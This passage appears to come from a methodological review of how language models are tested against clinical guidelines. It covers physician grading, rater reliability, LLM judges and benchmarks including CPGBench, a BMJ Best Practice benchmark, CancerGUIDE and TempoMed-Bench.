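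The researchers had already built a statistical model that predicted which treatment was more likely to keep a patient off the ventilator. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, check each prediction against the patient's notes and a summary of two guidelines and make the final recommendation. Three critical-care physicians reviewed 20 cases and judged that 19 of the recommendations (95 per cent) matched the guidelines. Overall, they agreed with only 13 (65 per cent), so there were at least six recommendations that they judged to match the guidelines but did not agree with.

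In the case review, one of several reasons for the gap was that the model missed conditions that made a mask dangerous, such as vomiting blood, confusion or right-sided heart failure. Lu and colleagues had deliberately put little emphasis on these contraindications in the instructions. Many of them have to be checked at the bedside and may not be in the records, and the researchers planned for doctors to go through a list of them before acting on any recommendation. Even so, the grading shows that if an answer key covers only when to use a treatment, a recommendation can meet every criterion and still be wrong for a patient with a contraindication.

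In other cases, either treatment was acceptable, so the doctors' disagreement reflected a preference. The doctors also disagreed with each other. One accepted 17 of the 20 recommendations, another 14 and the third 15. All three figures are higher than the overall 13, so the size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers combined the verdicts. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10 if only the most lenient reviewer's verdicts are used.

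The 65 per cent figure should not be applied to ordinary patients, because the researchers chose the 20 cases to be challenging and included some where the language model overrode the statistical model. The reviewers found errors or important omissions in 11 of the explanations, and thought that those in two cases could cause severe harm or death. These rates would probably be lower in a random sample.

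The doctors may sometimes have been wrong when they disagreed with the system. Lu and colleagues also looked at 1,261 past admissions to see how patients fared when their treatment matched its recommendation. When it recommended high-flow oxygen, 24 per cent of the patients who received it later needed a ventilator, compared with 53 per cent of those who got the mask instead. However, the mask group had only 17 patients, and doctors may have chosen the mask for them because they were sicker. The researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and some measures of severity, but accept that such differences could still explain part of the result.

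### How well the raters agree

The Chinese study *Comparing Chinese-language large language models for caregiver questions about developmental dysplasia* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the clearest tests of whether a guideline makes raters agree. It covers developmental dysplasia of the hip, in which a child's hip joint doesn't form properly. Six children's orthopaedic surgeons rated answers from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 without knowing which model had written them. For 31 questions that parents commonly ask, they used their own knowledge to rate clinical accuracy from 1 to 5. For another 22 questions taken from the 2023 Chinese guideline, they rated agreement with the guideline on a similar scale.

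The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. An ICC of 1 would mean perfect reliability. It was 0.826 for clinical accuracy but only 0.519 for agreement with the guideline, so the surgeons were less consistent when they compared the answers with the guideline than when they relied on their own judgement.

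Both figures are for the average of all six surgeons' ratings, which is more reliable than any one surgeon's rating. A standard formula gives an ICC of about 0.44 for one surgeon's accuracy rating and 0.15 for one surgeon's guideline rating. By the same formula, it would take about 17 surgeons to raise the ICC for the guideline ratings to 0.75, the threshold for good reliability on the study's scale, while many studies use one or two raters.

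Part of this weakness is statistical. Most answers scored 4 or 5 for agreement with the guideline, and when scores vary so little, even small disagreements between raters lower the ICC. The researchers also pooled both models' answers, which raised the ICC for accuracy because the models were further apart on accuracy (4.70 and 3.69) than on guideline agreement (4.44 and 3.82). The two sets of questions were also different. The study therefore gives no sign that guidelines make raters more consistent, though it doesn't prove that they make raters less consistent.

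The rating instructions may also have contributed. A guideline score had to reflect both whether the facts matched and whether the answer was clinically appropriate. The models had to answer in five sentences or fewer, so the surgeons often had to decide how much an omission mattered. The guideline has no criteria for deciding whether an answer that leaves out half of a recommendation deserves a 3 or a 4.

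Low reliability affects an overall comparison less than it affects the score for a single question. Each model received 132 guideline ratings, enough for much of the disagreement to average out, so Wang and colleagues could still show that DeepSeek-R1 did better under their conditions. But the headline figure depends on how researchers summarise the ratings. If a rating of 4 or more counts as agreement, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the guideline in 86 per cent of individual ratings, but on 100 per cent of questions when each question is judged by its median rating.

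Raters agreed well in the neurology study, where two neurologists sorted answers into correct, inaccurate and wrong with a kappa of 0.915. Masanneck and colleagues had written the questions to fit particular recommendations, prepared sample answers and defined each category in advance. The models they tested also ranged from 25 to 87 per cent correct, and it is easier to agree about answers that differ so much. Kappa and the ICC are different measures, so 0.915 can be compared only roughly with the ICC of 0.519.

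Agreement among Chen's oncologists fell in between, with all three giving the same score 62 per cent of the time. They disagreed mostly because replies were unclear, for example when a reply listed several treatments without specifying which to combine. Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists also sometimes interpreted the guideline differently.

A study with only one rater can't measure any of this. Krollmann and colleagues had one specialist write the key and another apply it. The figures they label kappa describe the model's agreement with the guideline and are the same as the plain percentages. Their 0.80 for pancreatic cancer, for example, means eight cases out of ten, so it isn't comparable with the kappas of other studies.

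Using a published guideline therefore doesn't make the grade objective, because the score still depends on which surgeons read the answer and how strict they are.

### What reviews of these studies have found

The largest review of reporting, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), covers 137 studies that tested chatbots' health advice in the first wave of research, up to October 2023. Only 21 (15 per cent) judged the answers by clinical guidelines. In 89 (65 per cent), the investigators relied on their own opinion without citing a source.

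Other basic safeguards were rare. Sixteen studies blinded their raters, 18 described a standard procedure or training for them, and none put the answers in random order. Three calculated beforehand how many questions they needed. Fewer than half published the chatbots' full answers, so readers of the rest could not regrade them, and only one fully identified the model version. Huo and colleagues did not rate the quality of the studies' evidence because no good, validated tool existed.

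*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a later review, did rate the quality of its studies. It includes 15 studies that compared language models' answers with cancer teams' decisions. Four tested ChatGPT-3.5 on breast cancer, with 10 or 20 cases each, and the review rated their quality as low or moderate. Agreement was 16 per cent in one of the four and 83 per cent in another. ChatGPT-3.5's ability is very unlikely to have varied that much, so most of the difference must come from the cases, the instructions, the scoring or chance.

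This makes averages across studies hard to interpret. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* (Hao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of many tasks and reported an average accuracy of 76.2 per cent. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) accepted studies that used either guidelines or human consensus as the standard. In Brandenburg, those two standards agreed fully in only 70 per cent of cases, so a model could score well against one and badly against the other.

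Averages can also hide the direction of errors. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, tested models on a dental guideline and found that high overall agreement could hide differences in the balance of false positives and false negatives, which changed with the model and the wording of the instructions. In the Brandenburg runs, the model recommended too much treatment six times and too little six times. Both kinds of error lower an agreement score equally, though one patient would have had unnecessary chemotherapy and another would have missed treatment that might have prevented a relapse.

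Researchers now have a reporting checklist, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice on vitamin D deficiency, researchers using CHART should report the exact model, how they developed and asked the questions, the reference standard, and any harmful answers. Reporting these details would fill many of the gaps that Huo and colleagues found, but a fully reported study can still have a poor answer key or too few raters. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, which tested advice on mouth ulcers, followed the checklist but did not treat this as proof that its scoring method was valid.

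Some recent studies draw cautious conclusions. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* tested five chatbots with 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common vaginal infection. All five produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content, but the paper does not rank them, because it covers only answers given over five days.

Researchers can also unintentionally choose questions that suit one model or have unusually clear answers. Using every recommendation from one body avoids this. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, tested 35 models on all 142 USPSTF recommendations available in May 2025. Even one answer per model to each recommendation would produce 4,970 answers, more than a few specialists could easily grade without an LLM judge.

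## Automated benchmarks built from guideline text

AMEGA, a test of guideline adherence that Fast and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2024, was a step towards automated grading. According to Tan and colleagues, it has 135 open-ended questions about 20 medical cases in 13 specialties, and relied on experts to write them. Newer benchmarks use language models for nearly every step, from reading the guideline to grading the answer.

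### One conversation for each recommendation

CPGBench, built by Tan and colleagues, is the largest of these by number of guidelines. They downloaded 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies and guideline websites, and GPT-4o removed those that were not clinical practice guidelines, such as position papers. Dropping everything from before 2015 left 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. GPT-4o then extracted 32,155 recommendations. Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany supplied 63 per cent of them and the United States only 13 per cent, so this test leans less towards American medicine than most.

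For each recommendation, a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives a patient the recommended advice, and marked the sentence that contains the advice. Each conversation is used in two tests.

In the detection test, the model under test reads the whole conversation with the mark removed, then must list the guideline recommendations it finds and name the guideline each one comes from. One score is how often the list includes the target recommendation, and another is how often the model gives the right guideline title.

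In the adherence test, a program cuts the conversation off just before the doctor gives the advice, and the model writes the next reply. The model's instructions don't mention guidelines. GPT-4o judges whether the reply contains the recommendation. The table gives the results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Found the recommendation | Named the guideline | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
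| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

All eight models came out between April 2024 and August 2025, so current models would probably do better. Tan and colleagues interpret the results as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them, because every model scored lower on adherence than on detection.

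That reading assumes that detection tests knowledge, which it does only weakly. The doctor in the conversation has already given the advice, so a model can find it by listing everything the doctor recommends, with no penalty for listing too much. Llama-3-8B had the lowest adherence but found almost exactly as many recommendations as GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 came first in detection, perhaps partly because it wrote the conversations. Naming the guideline is a better test of memory, since the conversation doesn't include the title, but being able to name it may not matter to patients.

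### Whether leaving out a recommendation is an error

A reply fails the adherence test if it leaves out the one recommendation that the conversation was built around. Some of the worked examples in the judge's instructions are debatable. In one, the guideline says that adults with Down syndrome should have a blood test for diabetes every three years from the age of 30. The reply tells a patient that the clinic will arrange some blood tests and a physical examination and then decide what to do next. The judge must score this 0 because it doesn't mention diabetes. A doctor might first want to ask which blood tests the clinic had in mind, since they could include the diabetes test.

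Another example concerns a recommendation that women have children younger and breastfeed for longer to lower their risk of breast cancer. Someone whose aunt has the disease gets a long reply about family history, diet, alcohol, mammograms and much else. The reply passes only because one line mentions earlier pregnancy and breastfeeding, though the advice would not obviously be worse without that line.

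The test also allows only one reply, so a model that asked the patient a question before giving advice, as doctors often do, would probably score 0.

Fifty-six doctors licensed in China rated 1,500 of the conversations and judged that in more than 99 per cent it was at least partly reasonable to expect the recommendation in the next reply. This doesn't mean that omitting it would be wrong, because several recommendations may be reasonable at the same point. If there were five, a good reply had room for three, and the target were picked from the five at random, good replies would pass 60 per cent of the time, close to what GPT-5 scored. The real rate for good replies should be higher, since each conversation leads up to its target, but nobody has measured it. Specialists could provide a comparison by writing their own replies to a few hundred of these conversations.

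In other cases the judge is too lenient. When a guideline advises against something, the judge passes any reply that doesn't mention it. One guideline recommends peer support for people starting eye injections, meaning the chance to talk to someone who has had the treatment. In the worked example, a reply passes because it says many people feel nervous at first, although it never suggests talking to anyone. A score of 63.2 per cent therefore reflects some undeserved passes and some undeserved failures, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

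Tan and colleagues used a language model to pick out 6,632 recommendations where a delay or mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5's adherence on these was 61.3 per cent, slightly lower than on the full set. This would be the most worrying result if the selection were reliable. But the subset may include many recommendations that are not urgent, because the selecting model was instructed to treat a recommendation as critical whenever its wording was ambiguous or lacked context.

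### Ten years of guidelines in one answer key

CPGBench treats every recommendation issued between 2015 and August 2025 as correct. Tan and colleagues excluded documents marked as archived on a website but kept those with no stated status. The answer key could therefore include both an old edition that was never taken down by its publisher and the edition that replaced it.

Often this does no harm, because successive editions of a guideline can make the same recommendation. American guidance on flu vaccination comes out every year, and the 2022 and 2024 editions both recommend a yearly vaccine for everyone aged six months or over. Such overlap also helps explain how GPT-4o could follow some guidelines published after its release.

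Including both the 2016 and the 2022 USPSTF editions in the key would make grading less accurate for aspirin. A reply telling the 55-year-old to start aspirin would match the 2016 edition and contradict the 2022 one, and a reply advising him to weigh the choice with his doctor would do the opposite. If the judge applied both recommendations strictly, neither reply could score more than one out of two.

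More recommendations in CPGBench date from 2022 than from any other year, so many of them were at least two and a half years old when the collection ended. Hardly any of the outdated recommendations in the Spanish study had been reversed outright, so expired advice probably has little effect on the overall score but a large effect on scores for topics where medicine has changed. Tan and colleagues extracted a publication date for every recommendation, so an evaluator could report scores by year or keep only the latest edition of each guideline.

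### From a reference work to a patient

Bergamaschi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using a single, regularly updated source, BMJ Best Practice, which has an article (called a monograph) on each condition. The main benchmark uses the American editions as they stood in July 2026, and separate sets test regional differences and recent changes.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first turns each monograph into lists of possible diagnoses, tests and complications, and a decision tree for treatment. The paper illustrates the tree with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. If the patient is unstable, the tree leads to an immediate electric shock, timed to the heartbeat, to restore a normal rhythm. If the patient is stable and can be treated as an outpatient, it leads to drugs that slow the heart, an anticoagulant to prevent clots, and treatment of other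 risk factors. The researchers simplified this tree from an older edition, so it is not current advice.

The tree also records how treatments relate to each other. Treatments that a patient needs together get separate entries, while alternatives share one entry. A treatment to try if the first one fails becomes a further branch. This makes the grading fairer, because a plan shouldn't lose marks for naming only one acceptable drug for slowing the heart, but it should lose marks for omitting the anticoagulant.

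A program then checks that the tree has no loops and that every branch ends in a treatment. Next, language models compare the tree with the monograph and flag anything missing or wrong. They must also flag any drug, dose or test that the monograph doesn't contain, even if it is good medicine. This stops a model from adding its own recommendations to the answer key, but the checks wouldn't catch a mistake in the monograph itself.

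For each path down the tree, Gemini 3 Flash writes two to four patient cases. Some are typical, while others have unusual symptoms, are borderline or need urgent care. Each case must contain enough detail to lead down that path and no other, so "high fever" becomes an exact temperature. A patient on the unstable branch for atrial fibrillation would need symptoms and readings that rule out treatment at home. Further checks compare each case with the monograph, and if a case fails, the model gets up to five more attempts. The process produced 32,621 cases, from which the researchers drew 3,200, split equally among diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications.

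The judge marks each plan on the four-point scale from contraindicated or dangerous (1) to adherent (4). For the stable patient, a plan with a suitable alternative drug would get 4, and one that omits the anticoagulant would probably get 2. A plan to send the unstable patient home would get 1.

This design addresses the main weakness of CPGBench. Because each case's details point to one branch of the tree, leaving out that branch's main treatment is much more clearly a mistake. The cases are less realistic, though, since patients rarely arrive with all the relevant facts written down. Specialists did not write or check the cases individually, and the researchers found a few with errors in the tree or an unclear setting.

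### What the models scored

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the seven models in the test, scored as follows.

| What the model had besides the case | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.1% |
| Web search, with four drafts merged into one | 84.6% |
| Up to five full monographs that it chose by title | 88.9% |
| Excerpts that it chose from up to five monographs | 91.3% |
| The right monograph in full | 92.4% |
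| The right excerpt | 96.2% |

The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 71.6 per cent when given only the case. For every model and condition, fewer than 1 per cent of plans got the lowest grade.

A model does worse with the whole monograph than with part of it, and one case shows how this happens. A patient has sciatica with weakness in the foot, and the monograph calls for an immediate MRI scan. With the excerpt, the model usually ordered the scan. With the full text, it usually put the scan off because it applied a rule that is correct for simple back pain lasting less than six weeks but not for this patient.

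Finding the right monograph is a separate problem. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five monographs by title, it included the right one in 97 per cent of the treatment cases but only 56 per cent of the diagnosis cases. The condition is usually known in treatment cases, whereas in diagnosis cases symptoms such as tiredness and weight loss could match dozens of monographs.

The 96.2 per cent shows that the model can nearly always apply a passage to a patient once someone has found the right passage. It isn't a good estimate of how well the model would treat patients, because the excerpt is the same extracted record that the case was written from and so gave the model most of the answer. Some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark. In a case about investigating Crohn's disease, the answer key included antibiotics, but the excerpt covered only tests and the antibiotics were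 in another section.

### How far to trust the judge

All these scores depend on the judge, which was Gemini 3.8 Flash itself. It gave the same grade as physicians to 178 of 200 plans written by AI, or 89 per cent. But the physicians gave 158 of the plans the top grade of 4, so a judge that awarded 4 to every plan would have agreed with them 79 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.67.

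The judge also erred more often on flawed plans than on sound ones. It passed 13 of the 42 plans that physicians faulted as fully adherent, and marked down 8 of the 158 that they considered sound. If it made errors at the same rates in the main test, a real improvement of ten percentage points would show up as only about six, and a perfect model would score about 95 per cent, which is less than Gemini 3.8 Flash scored with the right excerpt. Either the judge was somewhat more generous in the main test or the estimate from 200 plans is too rough, and we can't tell which without physicians' grades for the main test's answers.

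Even 89 per cent is probably too high. The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions using the same 200 plans, so the figure doesn't show how well the judge would grade new ones. The physicians also saw the grade from an earlier version of the judge before confirming or correcting it, and people tend to stay close to a suggested grade. Only one of the 200 plans was dangerous enough for a physician to give it the lowest grade. The judge caught it, but one case is too few to estimate how many dangerous plans it would miss among thousands.

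When the researchers ran the judge again on the same plans, 98.5 per cent of the grades stayed the same, and padding a plan with extra words changed few grades. These results show only that the judge is consistent. Gemini models also extracted the answer key, wrote the cases and supplied all the answers, which Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge could favour Gemini models.

CPGBench compared its judge with clinicians and medical students, who marked 600 replies as matching the recommendation fully, partly or not at all. The judge could only pass or fail a reply. Its kappa for adherence was 0.70, but that leaves out the replies that people marked as partial matches, about 44 per cent of the total. The judge passed 43 per cent of those and failed the rest. Passing them all would have given a score in that sample 44 points higher than failing them all, so the score depends heavily on how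 the judge treats partial matches.

A better check would use new answers from both models and doctors, and deliberately include additional dangerous ones. Several doctors would grade each answer without seeing the judge's grade, which would also show how often the graders agree with each other. Bergamaschi and colleagues recommend a similar check. Until someone runs one, small differences between models on these benchmarks deserve little weight.

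### Doctors with and without the model's advice

Bergamaschi and colleagues also divided the 200 cases among nine primary care physicians, one per case. For each case, the physician wrote a plan and could use ordinary references but not AI. The physician then saw a plan by Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. The judge graded both versions without being told where they came from.

| Type of case | Cases | Alone | After seeing the AI's plan |
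|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 95 | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52 | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care | 53 | 30% | 60% |
| All | 200 | 50.5% | 70.0% |

Only 2 per cent of these doctors' unaided plans got the lowest grade, so the first column of scores does not mean that they would mistreat half their patients. More than half of the cases belonged in a hospital or with a specialist, and a family doctor could reasonably refer such patients without knowing the full protocol.

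The rest of the gap has much to do with how doctors write. For the stable patient with atrial fibrillation, a doctor might prescribe the two drugs, note "review in two weeks", and leave the conversation about weight and alcohol for that visit. An AI plan would probably include advice on these risk factors, along with several blood tests, a heart scan, a sleep study and a referral to a cardiologist. If the key includes the advice, the doctor can lose marks for not writing it down, while the AI loses little or nothing for an unneeded sleep study.

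Bergamaschi and colleagues warn that their grading penalises omissions more heavily than extra tests and referrals, so a model can score higher by being as complete as a checklist. A doctor has to consider the patient's time and the hospital's money, but a model can list another test without using either. They cite earlier research in which language models recommended more expensive care than the patients' doctors did. The judge is instructed to mark down unnecessary hospital admission and premature surgery, but its instructions contain little about unnecessary blood tests. The check with padded plans doesn't remove the worry, because the padding added words without changing the medical actions.

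The same bias makes the 19.5-point improvement hard to interpret. Most changes were additions. Physicians added an examination, bedside test or risk score in 37.5 per cent of cases, and a scan or special study in 30 per cent. Some of these must have been things they had missed, especially in the specialist cases, but others may only have made the plan look more thorough. The physicians also had a second chance to think, and no comparison group revised its plans without AI.

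Seeing the AI's plan improved the physicians' grade in 51 cases and lowered it in six. They would have scored higher by copying the AI, whose own plans the same judge rated adherent in 163 of the 200 cases (81.5 per cent). But copying would have been a mistake in at least one case, where the AI's plan was to start thyroid hormone before the confirming test and the physician refused.

An evaluator could reduce the bias by adding a list of tests and referrals the patient does not need to the answer key, and deducting marks for each one the model recommends. Some entries would come from the "do not" recommendations in guidelines. Guidelines seldom list everything a doctor could harmlessly leave out, though, so clinicians would have to write much of the list. The list matters more if developers use the score as a training reward, because the model would otherwise learn to write ever longer plans.

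### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Physicians' time is the scarce resource in this work. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) examined how much of it they could replace by measuring how often models disagree. For their test, they converted the NCCN guideline for the most common type of lung cancer into a decision tree. Thirteen oncologists read the notes of 121 real patients and traced each patient's path through the tree to a treatment. This took more than 130 hours, or over an hour per patient.

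A model reads the same notes and traces its own path. Since the answer is a series of steps in a known tree, a program can compare it with the oncologist's path and treatment without an LLM judge. Unell and colleagues avoided using a judge because its grades could vary from one model to the next.

Most hospitals and developers don't have 130 hours of oncologists' time, so the researchers looked for signs of accuracy that don't require an expert. The simplest is how consistently a model answers when given the same notes several times. If it recommends surgery followed by chemotherapy nine times out of ten, the answer is more likely to be right than if it splits evenly between surgery and radiotherapy. Another sign is agreement between different models.

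They used these signs in two ways, first to compare models. Four of their six substitute tests used real notes and treated an answer as correct when a model kept repeating it or when different models agreed on it. The other two used patients that a model had invented to fit a known path. Scores on the substitute tests correlated at up to 0.88 with scores based on the oncologists' answers, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The typical error was about eight percentage points, so a developer could use such a test to drop the weakest models early, but not to choose between two that are five points apart.

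The second use was to estimate whether an individual answer is right. A statistical model combined the signs of agreement into a confidence score. A randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is good enough to decide which patients' notes an oncologist should read first, but hardly enough to accept the other answers without review. The method still needs some expert labels, because the statistical model was trained on the oncologists' cases.

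Agreement measures only how stable an answer is. A model that learned the 2016 advice on aspirin might repeat it ten times out of ten, and other models trained on the same articles might give the same answer. Consistency is therefore least useful when a recommendation has been superseded, which is when an evaluator most needs a warning. Conversely, when a guideline allows either chemotherapy or monitoring, a model that alternates between them looks unreliable even though both answers are permitted.

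The method is probably most useful for deciding which cases in an answer key experts should review. They could review every case on which the models disagree, plus a random sample of those on which the models agree. Only the random sample could reveal a mistake that all the models share.

### Tests that outsiders cannot inspect

None of the three projects has released its full set of real test material. BMJ Publishing Group licensed its monographs to Google for the study, and Bergamaschi and colleagues say that neither the monographs nor the cases derived from them can currently be released. They published their instructions to the models and some example cases. Tan and colleagues do not release their conversations because most medical institutions restrict redistribution of their guidelines, but they list the websites they used and promise to release the code for rebuilding the set. The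 patient notes in *CancerGUIDE* are not licensed for release, though Unell and colleagues share their code and some invented patients.

This makes the grades harder to dispute. With the BMJ benchmark, a reader can subscribe to the reference work but can't see which passage became which criterion, or whether the model that extracted the criteria made a mistake. Other researchers also can't run the 3,200 cases on other companies' models, so the only published scores are for Google's own models.

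Rebuilding a test from public websites does not reliably reproduce the original, because guideline bodies revise and remove pages. Someone who ran the CPGBench code a year later would collect a different set of recommendations and could not compare the scores directly. Keeping a test private does have the advantage of making it less likely to end up in a model's training data.

As a compromise, a publisher could let an independent body hold the cases, run them on any model and show individual items to critics on request. Releasing a public sample of perhaps 200 cases, with the source passage beside each criterion, would let outsiders estimate how often the answer key is wrong. Both options would need the publisher's agreement, and permission to read a guideline online may not include permission to process it with a language model or to publish questions based on it. Because a benchmark that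 can't be shared is hard to correct, an evaluator planning to use NICE or NCCN text should settle both permissions with the publisher before building the test.

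## Experiments that change the country or edition of the guideline

Researchers can test how much a model's score depends on the choice of guideline by keeping the patient the same and changing the guideline. A benchmark with only one answer key can't measure this. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 45-year-old Korean woman who asks whether she is obese. Her body mass index (BMI) is 24.2, her waist measures 87 cm, and she has diabetes and a fatty liver. The question has two versions, which differ only in the guideline year they name. The Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline set the cut-off at a BMI of 25, so the correct answer for that year is no. Under the society's 2024 guideline, doctors should also consider waist size and related illnesses, which changes the correct answer to yes.

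An experimenter can change the country or year in the question, the guideline text that the model reads, or the answer key that the judge uses. Changing only the answer key can change the score but not the model's answer. Changing the question or the guideline text shows whether the model's answer changes, and whether it moves closer to the edition the experimenter chose.

### A statin at 46 and a blood pressure drug at 57

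Bergamaschi and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind alongside their main benchmark. The regional one covers 82 conditions for which BMJ Best Practice has an American and an international edition with different advice. For each condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the differences between the two editions, ignoring those that wouldn't affect care, such as "acetaminophen" for "paracetamol". It then checked each difference again and kept only those that would lead a doctor to a different decision. Finally, it wrote cases of patients whose treatment depends on the difference, each with an American and an international answer key. This produced 731 pairs.

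In one pair, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and few other risks. Her chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years is 4.5 per cent on QRISK3, the calculator that British doctors use. The American edition recommends a moderate dose of a statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their risk. The international edition follows NICE here and recommends routinely offering a statin only when the risk is at least 10 per cent. She should therefore start a statin in the United States but not in England.

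The other experiment tests whether models' answers reflect new advice. BMJ's editors revised 283 of the American monographs between December 2025 and September 2026, but only 140 of those revisions included a change that affected care. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 630 cases about these changes, and the judge graded the answers against the newer text.

One of these cases is a man of 57 with stage 1 hypertension, which American guidelines define as 130–139 over 80–89. The older text recommended a drug at a ten-year risk of 10 per cent or more, and the newer one lowered the threshold to 7.5 per cent. The calculator changed as well, but the man's risk is 8.1 per cent on the old one and 8.4 per cent on the new one, so his treatment changes because of the lower threshold. The newer text adds a drug to the changes in diet and habits that the older one recommended for him.

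Both patients fall between two thresholds because the cases were meant to expose disagreement. The scores therefore measure how models handle conflicts between editions, not how often such conflicts would arise for ordinary patients.

### How far the scores moved

Seven Gemini models answered every case in four ways: with no help, after a web search, with the right edition to read, and with the wrong one. In the regional experiment, every case stated which country the patient was in. The table shows averages across the models. Several figures come from adding or subtracting the differences that Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

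| What the model had besides the case | American version | International version | Revised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% | 58.1% | 70.9% |
| Web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 75.5% |
| The right edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 85.9% |
| The wrong edition | Below 69.2% | Below 58.1% | Below 70.9% |

Without help, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the American versions. They usually identified the patient's location. Some plans for patients outside the United States mentioned NHS services, the British emergency number or Hartmann's solution (a British name for a common intravenous fluid), but still used American criteria for diagnosis or treatment.

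This preference for American advice is only partial. If the two keys in a pair conflict, no single plan can pass both, so a model that ignored the country could score at most 100 points across the two versions, for example 60 on the American and 40 on the international. The models averaged 127.3 without help, so in at least 27 per cent of pairs they must have changed the plan to suit the country and passed both versions. When they had the right edition to read, this minimum rose to 59 per cent.

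The gap between the American and international scores is a poor measure of progress on its own, because a model could narrow it by getting worse at American medicine. Reading the right edition cut the gap from 11.1 points to 5.4, and a web search cut it to 6.5. But the international score was 77.0 per cent with the right edition and only 62.3 per cent with a search. The search narrowed the gap partly by slightly lowering the American score. Evaluators should therefore publish both scores.

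It isn't clear why 5.4 points remain even when the models are given the right text. They may still favour the American advice they learned in training. The international cases may also be harder, or their keys less clear. BMJ's international edition combines guidance from the United States, Britain, the rest of Europe, Oceania and elsewhere, so it doesn't always match what doctors do in any one country. If the cases are harder, some of the original 11.1 points would not come from a preference for American advice. Grading the failed international plans against the American key would help settle this by showing how many were correct by American standards.

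Other research suggests that models favour the medicine of rich Western countries. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT could not reliably recommend the right bowel cancer screening for the user's country. They also describe a benchmark, Africa Health Check, in which medical models mostly recommended Western treatments where clinicians in local health systems would have prescribed something else.

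In the experiment on revised advice, the models often gave the old recommendation. Reading the new text helped by 15.0 points, compared with 4.6 for searching the web. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or return older and American pages alongside the right one.

However, "revised" here means revised by BMJ, which sometimes happens after the advice has changed elsewhere. The lower threshold for the man of 57 comes from an American cardiology guideline published in 2025, but the December 2025 monograph still had the old one. A model that recommended a drug for him that month would have been following the latest American guideline, and a grader using the monograph would have marked it wrong. Changes like this, which were public before BMJ adopted them, may account for some of the 70.9 per cent that models scored without help.

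The judge had more help in these experiments than in the main benchmark, because its instructions described the difference between the editions and what to look for. That should make it better at spotting answers that follow the wrong region's guideline, but nobody has compared its grades on these cases with physicians'. As in the main benchmark, Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers.

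### Asking about an earlier year

To build TempoMed-Bench, Guan and colleagues collected guidelines from PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers, and used a language model to link each one to earlier guidelines from the same body on the same topic. This gave 3,411 sequences, most with only one earlier edition. Language models then extracted the changes between editions and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong alternatives and "I do not know".

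When GPT-5 got a question about current advice wrong, it usually chose the outdated recommendation. It did so in 15.1 per cent of its answers, and chose one of the two other wrong options in 2.9 per cent. Outdated advice is hard for a patient to spot, since an old leaflet or website may well contain the same advice.

Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the date the training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training data because other papers have had less time to cite them. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will answer accurately about a guideline just because it came out before the training data ended.

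The models did much worse when the question named an earlier edition, as in the 2022 version of the Korean case. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7 to 37.7 per cent, and GPT-4.1's fell from 78.1 to 27.4 per cent. A doctor reviewing old records or a lawyer deciding whether a treatment was reasonable at the time might need the 2022 answer, though a patient today seldom does.

Part of this fall may come from the wording of the options. One question asks how a radiotherapy department should introduce electronic safety checklists under a 2023 guideline. The right option is the longest and most thorough, and one of the wrong ones removes all human checks, so a model could get this right without knowing the guideline. If the question named the earlier edition, guessing the most thorough option would give the wrong answer. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, chose the current recommendation 60.1 per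 cent of the time, which also seems suspiciously high when random guessing among the five options would give 20 per cent.

In another test, the models had to agree or disagree with the old recommendation and the new one for each year from 2000 to 2026. A perfect model would switch from the old to the new in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5 did this in 3.6 per cent of cases, and in 78.2 per cent its answers followed no consistent pattern. The test is demanding because each case needs 54 answers. If one wrong answer broke the pattern, a model that got each answer right 98 per cent of the time would produce a perfect pattern in only about a third of cases, though that is still far more than GPT-5 managed.

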